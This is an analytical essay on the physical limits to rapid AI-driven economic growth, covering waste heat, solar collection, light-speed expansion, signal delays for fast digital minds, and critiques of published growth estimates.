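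A finished swarm that used all the Sun's light would still have to radiate the same amount of energy as heat from its outer surface. Computers at 300 kelvin could do that only if they were spread over a sphere with 1.7 times the radius of the Earth's orbit. The Earth, inside this 27 °C shell, could get no cooler than the shell itself. That would make it at least 12 °C warmer than it is now, which would be lethal in most places where people live. To keep the Earth habitable, people would have to leave the swarm well short of complete or make it larger and colder.

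### Growth at the speed of light

Once an economy uses all of the Sun's output, about 44 doublings above the baseline, it can get more power only from other stars. Nothing travels faster than light, so t years after the expansion begins it can have reached at most a sphere with a radius of t light-years. If each cubic light-year contains stars with a combined output of ρ, the available power is

P = (4π/3) × ρ × t³

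This is cubic growth, which is much slower than exponential growth in the long run. Its growth rate falls as 3/t, where t is the time since expansion began, and each doubling takes 26% of the time that has already passed. The next doubling takes 26 years after 100 years of expansion, and 2,600 years after 10,000.

Nachtrieb and Smith work out where exponential growth has to stop. An economy growing at a continuous rate g has to push its frontier outwards at a speed of gR/3, where R is the frontier's distance. That speed reaches the speed of light, c, at

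R = 3c/g

At 15% growth a year, the limit comes at 20 light-years. The stars within that distance give off about 50 times as much light as the Sun, most of it from Sirius, Altair and Procyon, which is enough for fewer than six more doublings. The paper's formula gives 134 times the Sun's light, enough for seven doublings, because it treats every star as being as bright as the Sun, when most are much dimmer.

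The faster an economy grows, the sooner it reaches the limit. An economy that doubles every year reaches it at 4.3 light-years, about the distance of the nearest stars, while one that doubles every month reaches it at 0.36 light-years, a distance within which the Sun is the only star. For a fast-growing economy, exponential growth in power therefore effectively ends once it uses all of the Sun's output.

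Even cubic growth would not last. The disc of our galaxy is only about 1,000 light-years thick, so beyond that scale the number of stars within reach grows with the square of the distance. On the largest scales, the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away too fast for any probe to reach. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes launched from here could reach about 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light and about 4 billion at 99% of the speed of light.

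### Minds far apart

Distance also affects what kind of society could use this power. The table gives one-way signal times and how long each would feel to one of Hanson's typical ems, which think a thousand times faster than a person.

| Signal path | Time | As it seems to a typical em |
|---|---|---|
| Ground to a satellite 600 km overhead | 2 milliseconds | 2 seconds |
| Earth to the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 21 minutes |
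| Across a full swarm at 300 kelvin | 29 minutes | 20 days |
| To the nearest star | 4.2 years | 4,200 years |

Fast minds in a swarm could talk normally only to others within about 15 kilometres. A flat array of that width at the Earth's distance from the Sun would collect about 72 gigawatts, enough for half a million typical ems on 2026 hardware. The swarm would consist of more than a thousand trillion such communities, which could exchange messages with each other but not converse normally.

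Human-speed minds would cope better with signal delays than faster minds, since the longest wait inside the swarm would be half an hour. They would also suit reversible computers, which save the most energy when they run slowly. Between stars, replies would take more than eight years, so even slow minds could not hold a conversation, and a firm or government could hardly manage a branch. Minds could still trade designs or send copies of themselves by radio to anyone who had built a receiver.

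### Could space industry start in time?

For growth to continue smoothly, space industry would have to be large by the time the Earth reached its limit. It is tiny now. Starlink has just over 10,000 satellites, all built on Earth, and by van Berkel's estimates of their solar panels, they generate less than 0.4 gigawatts in total.

If power use on Earth doubled every year, it would reach one petawatt in under six years. If it stopped there, the economy's total power use could double again only once industry in space also used a petawatt.

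| Power of space industry when the Earth stops at 1 PW | Doublings until it matches the Earth | Wait at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 20 | 20 years |
| 1 TW | 10 | 10 years |
| 100 TW | 3.3 | 3.3 years |

A project that began with a few tonnes of machines on the Moon would be far too small. Metzger's first stage alone takes about 20 years, although digital minds and better robots might make it much shorter.

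But an economy fifty times as large as today's could start much bigger. If it used 1% of its power to make rocket fuel, it could launch about a billion tonnes a year to low orbit. That is 14,000 Starship flights a day, around a seventh of today's airline flights. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, those launches would add 26 terawatts of satellites a year. Space industry would be about five doublings behind the Earth after one year of this, and three or four behind after several years, though only if the satellites came with factories that could make more of them.

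A pause of a few years therefore seems likely unless somebody invests heavily before growth reaches the Earth's limits. Private firms might not, because launching from Earth costs more than building on it until land or permission to release heat becomes expensive. Governments could bring the investment forward by announcing heat quotas years in advance, or might pay for it themselves if they feared a rival would reach the Moon's best sites first.

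## How many doublings fit before the limits bind?

Each of the limits on heat, land and sunlight can be expressed as a number of doublings of power use above the 20-terawatt baseline. For example, about 0.6 petawatts of added heat would warm the Earth by 1 K after climate feedbacks. That is 30 times the baseline, or log₂ 30 = 4.9 doublings. At one doubling a year, power use would reach that level in just under five years.

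| Limit | Power | Multiple of baseline | Doublings | At one a month | At one a year | At one every 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added heat warms the Earth by 1 K | 0.6–1.5 PW | 30–75 | 4.9–6.2 | 5–6 months | 5–6 years | 98–125 years |
| Solar panels cover all land | 4–6 PW | 200–300 | 7.6–8.2 | 8 months | 8 years | 153–165 years |
| Added heat warms the Earth by 7 K | 4.2–12 PW | 210–600 | 7.7–9.2 | 8–9 months | 8–9 years | 154–185 years |
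| Added heat could start a runaway greenhouse | 12–21 PW | 600–1,050 | 9.2–10.0 | 9–10 months | 9–10 years | 185–201 years |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 174 PW | 8,700 | 13.1 | 13 months | 13 years | 262 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ TW | 19 trillion | 44.1 | 3.7 years | 44 years | 882 years |

In the rows for 1 K and 7 K, only the lower figure includes climate feedbacks. The lower figure for land allows for losses in batteries and power lines.

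The heat limits matter most for an economy that runs on fuel, but they also apply to solar power on land. Panels covering all the land would supply about 4 petawatts and add about 2.4 petawatts of heat, enough for 4 K of warming. To keep warming below 1 K, panels could cover only about a quarter of the land. Panels on the open sea could cover more area before reaching the same limit, because they add almost no heat.

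The first four limits lie within about five doublings of one another. Allowing 7 K of warming instead of 1 K gives an economy nearly sixty more years of growth if its power use doubles every 20 years, but only about three if it doubles every year. The last row is only arithmetic, since even the optimistic plan for taking Mercury apart needs more than three decades to build the collectors.

All three time columns assume a constant growth rate. If the rate instead doubled with every three doublings of power, each doubling would take 79% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took a year, the first five would take 3.3 years and the first ten 4.4 years.

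With growth closer to its historical pace, the limits are centuries away. In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Thomas Murphy assumes that energy use grows from 18 terawatts by a factor of ten per century, or 2.3% a year. Energy use would then exceed all the sunlight reaching the Earth in just over 400 years and the Sun's whole output in about 1,300. Murphy uses the calculation to show that such growth is absurd, not to predict it, and thinks energy use will more likely peak within decades as fossil fuels decline.

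### Nachtrieb and Smith's 67 years

Nachtrieb and Smith get a much earlier date by assuming that energy use comes to grow at AI's growth rate. They write the time to any limit as t = k/r, where r is the continuous growth rate and k is the natural logarithm of the factor by which energy use can grow. For their boiling limit, k is about 10, or 14.4 doublings. At 15% a year, energy use reaches that limit in 67 years.

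Two of Nachtrieb and Smith's choices push this date in opposite directions. Using boiling as the limit makes it too late, since the climate would become unlivable at about a hundredth of that heat. But the 67-year figure also assumes that all of the world's energy use grows at 15% a year, which makes the date too early, because AI used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, or roughly 0.05 terawatts. In the last column of the table, AI's use grows at 15% a year from that level and everything else grows at 2%, the rates used in their simulation.

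| Limit | All energy use grows 15% a year | Only AI's use grows 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 K of warming (0.6 PW) | 23 years | 62 years |
| 7 K of warming (4.2 PW) | 36 years | 75 years |
| Their boiling limit (440 PW) | 67 years | 107 years |

The two errors nearly cancel. If only AI's energy use grew at 15% a year, the economy would reach the 7 K limit in about 75 years, close to the published figure.

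The simulation itself is harder to take seriously because it accounts for the fuel supply but not for whether the planet can shed the heat. In it, solar panels cover the land by about 2100, and fusion supplies the rest of the energy until the oceans run out of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, in 2200. By then the economy would be releasing more than 400,000 times as much heat as the Earth receives from the Sun.

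Nachtrieb and Smith also expect AI to use as much electricity as all other uses combined by about 2050. If those other uses grew at 2% a year, this would happen closer to 2056.

Smith works for Blue Origin, which hopes to launch computing satellites, and the paper calls collecting solar power in space "the obvious next step". This commercial interest is a reason to look hard at the assumption that 15% growth would continue for most of a century, though it does not affect the logarithms.

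### From power to output

An economy can grow faster than its energy use if it gets more value from each joule. Hein and Rudelle fitted a curve to world output and energy production from 1960 to 2015 and found that output rose as energy to the power 1.48. Taking logarithms turns this into a simple rule:

doublings of output = 1.48 × doublings of energy

Six doublings of energy would therefore come with about nine doublings of output. Energy per unit of output would fall by 20% each time output doubled.

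Hein and Rudelle use the curve to estimate the largest economy the Earth could support. With fusion or power from orbit, strong action on greenhouse gases and a 7 K limit on warming, they get 7,003 times the output of 2017, or 12.8 doublings. At 2% growth a year, the world would reach that output in 2464. Allowing for climate feedbacks lowers the estimate by about two doublings.

Without a new energy source, one estimate puts maximum output at only 14 times the 2017 level, because it caps renewable energy at about 114 terawatts. That is 3% of what solar panels covering all the world's land could supply. The cap assumes that people keep using most land for other things, so how much of the remaining five doublings of power they could reach depends on what they would give up for growth.

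The curve's very close fit to the data is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any two quantities that rise steadily will fit such a curve, and energy use doubled only about twice in those 55 years. In 2025, output grew more than twice as fast as energy use. If that ratio held, output would double about 14 times while energy use doubled six times.

Output per unit of energy could also grow more slowly in a fast-growing automated economy than it has historically. Much of the past gain came from decades of better engineering and a shift from goods to services. A copied steel mill uses as much energy as the original, so an economy that grew purely by copying would get only six doublings of output from six doublings of energy use. A fast-growing economy would also put more of its effort into metals and machinery, which take more energy than most services.

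Pueyo (2019), in *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation*, separates two kinds of improvement. One comes with experience, so costs fall as the total amount ever produced rises. The other comes with the passage of time. In Pueyo's model, the energy needed per unit of output is

c = c_f + a × Q^(−λ) × e^(−ht)

Here Q is cumulative production, λ measures learning from experience, h is the rate of improvement over time, a is a constant, and c_f is the thermodynamic floor. Far above the floor, a λ of about 0.32 with no improvement over time gives the same result as Hein and Rudelle's curve. A fast economy would keep the gains from experience because it would produce so much, but it would have little time for the gains that come with the passing years. Pueyo cites 1% a year as a typical rate for falling costs. At that rate, ten years of progress cuts the energy needed by only about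 a tenth. Digital researchers working at high speed might raise the rate a great deal.

Pueyo argues that λ is below 1, so learning from experience alone cannot stop energy use from rising while production grows. The remaining gains also shrink as production gets closer to the floor.

Nine doublings of output from six of energy would require energy per unit of output to fall by a factor of eight. *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011), an earlier post on Murphy's blog Do the Math, estimates that efficiency could improve only about twofold overall, or perhaps three- or fourfold. About two-thirds of US energy went through heat engines, such as car engines and power stations, which cannot improve much more than twofold. Refrigerators and LED lamps were already within a factor of about three of their limits. If this is right, better equipment would supply one or two of the three extra doublings,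 and the rest would have to come from producing different things.

That estimate is too low for an economy that uses most of its energy for computing, because the efficiency of ordinary chips can still double about eight times.

### Counting minds without counting gains twice

The number of digital minds could double many more times than power use could. By the IEA's estimate, data centres used 55 gigawatts of electricity in 2025, enough to run about 390 million minds on 2026 hardware at 140 watts each. The table shows how that number could grow before added heat reached 0.6 petawatts, if computing eventually took half of all power.

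| Source of growth | Doublings |
|---|---|
| Total power rises from 20 to 600 terawatts | 4.9 |
| Computing's share of power rises from 0.3% to 50% | 7.5 |
| Ordinary chips reach their efficiency limit | 8 |
| **Total** | **about 20** |

Twenty doublings would bring the population to about 550 trillion. The change in the middle row can happen only once and would leave the rest of the economy with half the power.

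Better software could add further doublings. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given AI ability has roughly halved each year. But the 140-watt figure already assumes software good enough to match a brain with 10¹⁵ operations a second, so only savings beyond that point count. If 10¹³ operations a second, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, turned out to be enough, software would add at most 6.6 doublings.

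A switch from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic can also be counted twice, once as a hardware gain and once as a software gain. The 12 doublings that some people hope for from reversible chips include the eight in the table, so adding the two figures would count those eight twice.

At their recent pace of one doubling every 2.7 years, chips would gain fewer than two doublings in the five years that an economy that doubles every year needs to reach 0.6 petawatts. The other six would come after power had stopped growing, unless AI sped up chip design.

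More minds do not mean equally more output, because thinking is only one input. Suppose power doubles six times, machines double with it, and minds double 14 times thanks to better chips. The textbook formula, with a weight of one-third on capital and two-thirds on labour, gives

(1/3 × 6) + (2/3 × 14) = 11.3 doublings of output

The true figure would probably be lower. Trammell and Korinek note that capital and labour are currently less interchangeable than this formula assumes, so additional minds would add less and less output without more machines to direct. A reasonable range for six doublings of power is therefore six to eleven doublings of output, with Hein and Rudelle's nine in the middle. Adding the eight doublings of chip efficiency to their nine would count some gains twice, because their historical curve already includes the effect of improvements in computers.

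### Can value grow when energy use cannot?

Once power use reaches its ceiling, further growth has to come from getting more value out of the same energy. Murphy and several economists have argued for years over how long such growth could last.

Murphy imagines an economy in which half of all activity depends heavily on physical resources. Physical activity then stops growing, while the whole economy continues to grow tenfold per century. After 100 years, physical goods are only 5% of the economy, and after 200 years they are 0.5%. Food, energy and materials would cost people almost nothing. Murphy considers this impossible for things that everyone needs and nobody can make more of, because one person could buy them all and raise the price. Murphy concludes that their share of spending must stop falling at some point, and that growth would then stop too.

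In this model, each doubling of output at constant energy use halves the physical share. If the share could fall from 50% to 25%, as in one of Murphy's examples, output could double once more. If it could fall from 50% to 0.5%, output could double between six and seven times.

The best-known version of the argument is Do the Math's *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, which recounts a dinner conversation with an economics professor. The economist Noah Smith, who trained in physics, replied in 2012 and later reposted his reply on Noahpinion. He agrees that energy use cannot grow forever, but says economists never assumed it would, since their long-run models cover decades rather than millennia. He also points out that air is vital, limited and free, yet nobody corners the market in it. Anyone who tried would drive up the price until they had to stop, and would then probably sell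 at a loss.

Smith is right that cornering a market rarely works, but air is a poor comparison for energy. There is more air than anyone wants, whereas an economy at its heat limit would have many competing uses for every watt. Digital minds would make that competition especially strong. A 140-watt mind uses about 1,230 kilowatt-hours a year. If its work were worth $10,000 a year after hardware costs, its owner could afford up to $8 per kilowatt-hour, some 80 times the US industrial price. Somebody would want to run another mind as long as it could earn more than the cost of its power. Murphy is therefore probably right that energy would not become almost free, but the reason is this demand rather than the risk of someone cornering the market.

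The economy could keep growing even if the output of physical goods stopped growing. Statisticians calculate growth roughly by averaging the growth of different goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. If physical goods kept a quarter of all spending and never grew, while everything else improved by 3% a year, the economy would grow by 2.25% a year. Scarce resources would become more expensive as people got richer, which would keep their share of spending from falling.

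Trammell and Korinek have a model that works this way. When machines can do all the work, its long-run growth rate is

growth of output = growth of technology / share of income going to natural resources

If natural resources receive a constant 5% of income and technology improves by 1% a year, output in the model grows by 20% a year indefinitely, even though the supply of resources is fixed. Murphy's conclusion therefore does not follow from logic alone. But this result depends on the assumption that more machines can make up for a shortage of resources without limit. Machines need power, so at a real heat limit the additional ones would stand idle.

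Further growth then depends on whether designs can keep improving, so that a fixed amount of energy produces things people value more. Smith suggests virtual worlds, where a simulated apple could be as enjoyable as a real one and take far less energy. Murphy doubts that everyone would want to live this way. Smith answers that the economy still grows if some people refuse, because everyone else gets richer. Digital minds would already live mostly in virtual worlds, so Murphy's objection is weaker for them than for people.

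Still, the improvement could not go on forever. Growth of 2% a year for 10,000 years would multiply output by 10⁸⁶, while the visible universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to provide a million times as much value as today's world economy. Smith also expects growth to end eventually, because people will be satisfied, perhaps after changing their own desires. An economy might double several more times without using more energy, but nobody knows whether it could do so three times or thirty.

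### How long would Hanson's em era last?

*A Post-Em-Era Hint*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, says the em era might last only a year or two in ordinary time, although typical ems could experience millennia. The arithmetic is right, since ems running a thousand times faster than people would live through one or two thousand years in that time.

Another Overcoming Bias post explains how such a length could arise. Hanson expected AI researchers to need two to four centuries to match human abilities without copying a brain. Over three centuries, an economy that doubles every 15 years would double 20 times. If ems arrived halfway through, the remaining ten doublings would take ten months at one a month. If only half of the em economy's growth came from innovation and the rest from making more ems, the same innovation would take 20 doublings, or 20 months.

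The premise now looks doubtful, since AI seems likely to match people long before anyone emulates a brain. But physical limits are a separate reason to expect such fast growth to be brief. By Hein and Rudelle's curve, ten doublings of output would require power use to double 6.8 times, to about 2.2 petawatts. Released as new heat, that much power would warm the Earth by more than 3 K after feedbacks. Twenty doublings of output would require 13.5 doublings of power use, to more than all the sunlight reaching the planet.

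Hanson's split between innovation and copying gives a somewhat better result for the longer era. If the ten doublings from innovation needed no extra power and the ten from copying each doubled power use, the economy would use about 20 petawatts. That is still near the top of the range at which the oceans might start to boil away. So a monthly-doubling economy could fit the shorter version of the em era on Earth only with a good deal of solar power at sea or some shading, and it could hardly fit the longer version at all.

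The estimate of a year or two depends mostly on output doubling every month. If output doubled once a year instead, which the evidence on factories and chips supports much better, ten to twenty doublings would take ten to twenty years. A typical em would experience that as 10,000 to 20,000 years. Ems could also go on living after fast growth ended, in an economy of constant size.

### What could slow growth sooner?

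Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reviewed nine objections to the idea that AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year or more. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth by 2100 at about even. They complained that people who cite physical limits rarely say how much growth those limits allow. At 30% a year, output doubles every 2.6 years. If power use kept pace, added heat would reach the 1 K limit after 13 to 16 years. The heat limit would therefore not prevent explosive growth from starting, but it would end that growth on Earth.

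Rising prices for scarce inputs would probably slow growth before then. Trammell and Korinek think that natural resources will slow growth only slightly in the foreseeable future, because they account for less than 5% of income and humanity uses less than a five-thousandth as much energy as the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface. But a factor of 5,000 is only 12.3 doublings, and heat becomes a serious problem after about five. How many years the "foreseeable future" covers therefore depends on the growth rate. Trammell and Korinek also note that if machines cannot replace a scarce resource, its owners receive a growing share of all income until growth stops.

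Higher energy prices would hit AI companies in particular. Nachtrieb and Smith expect higher prices to make some AI services unprofitable and slow the building of data centres. They also list other factors that could limit energy use: more efficient computing, a shift from training models to running them, and a shortage of human-written text to train on. Efficiency might not reduce energy use, though, because cheaper computing encourages people to use more.

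People could also slow growth by consuming more and investing less. In a simple model by Erdil and Besiroglu, a computer that does a person's work costs $15,000, and the growth rate is proportional to the share of output that people save. Saving 20% gives growth of about 30% a year, so saving 10% would give only about 15%. If equipment also wore out at 30% a year, people would have to save 40% to keep growth at 30%. Countries such as China have saved that much, but most rich countries save far less. Automation might raise saving, because it moves income from workers to owners of capital, who tend to save more.

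Demand might weaken as people got richer. They might prefer human teachers, athletes and priests, and the number of humans would not double every year. Erdil and Besiroglu think this objection underestimates how good AI could become at most other things. In Trammell and Korinek's analysis, saving can fall quickly enough to prevent accelerating growth only if people's desire for further consumption fades fast enough as they get richer. Their desire could fade that fast, but companies and governments might go on building for other reasons, such as military power, and the digital minds might have wants of their own.

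Regulation seems the most likely of these to matter, though it would be hard to sustain. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that it could keep growth from rising tenfold, but that this would generally require lasting global coordination, because the rewards for defecting would be large and the cost of training AI keeps falling. Rules that only slow construction are much easier to imagine. If permits stretched each doubling from one year to three, the 1 K limit would be 15 to 19 years away instead of five or six. Pueyo points out that people and institutions have a limited ability to react to ever-faster innovation. This might lead voters to demand a slower pace even where the technology worked.

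Investors might also stop investing before the limit if they could see it coming. Murphy warns that investment depends partly on faith in future growth and could fall quickly once that faith was gone. In a fast economy, however, this would prevent little growth. If a factory paid for itself in a year, it would still be worth building two years before the limit, when power use was only a quarter of its maximum.
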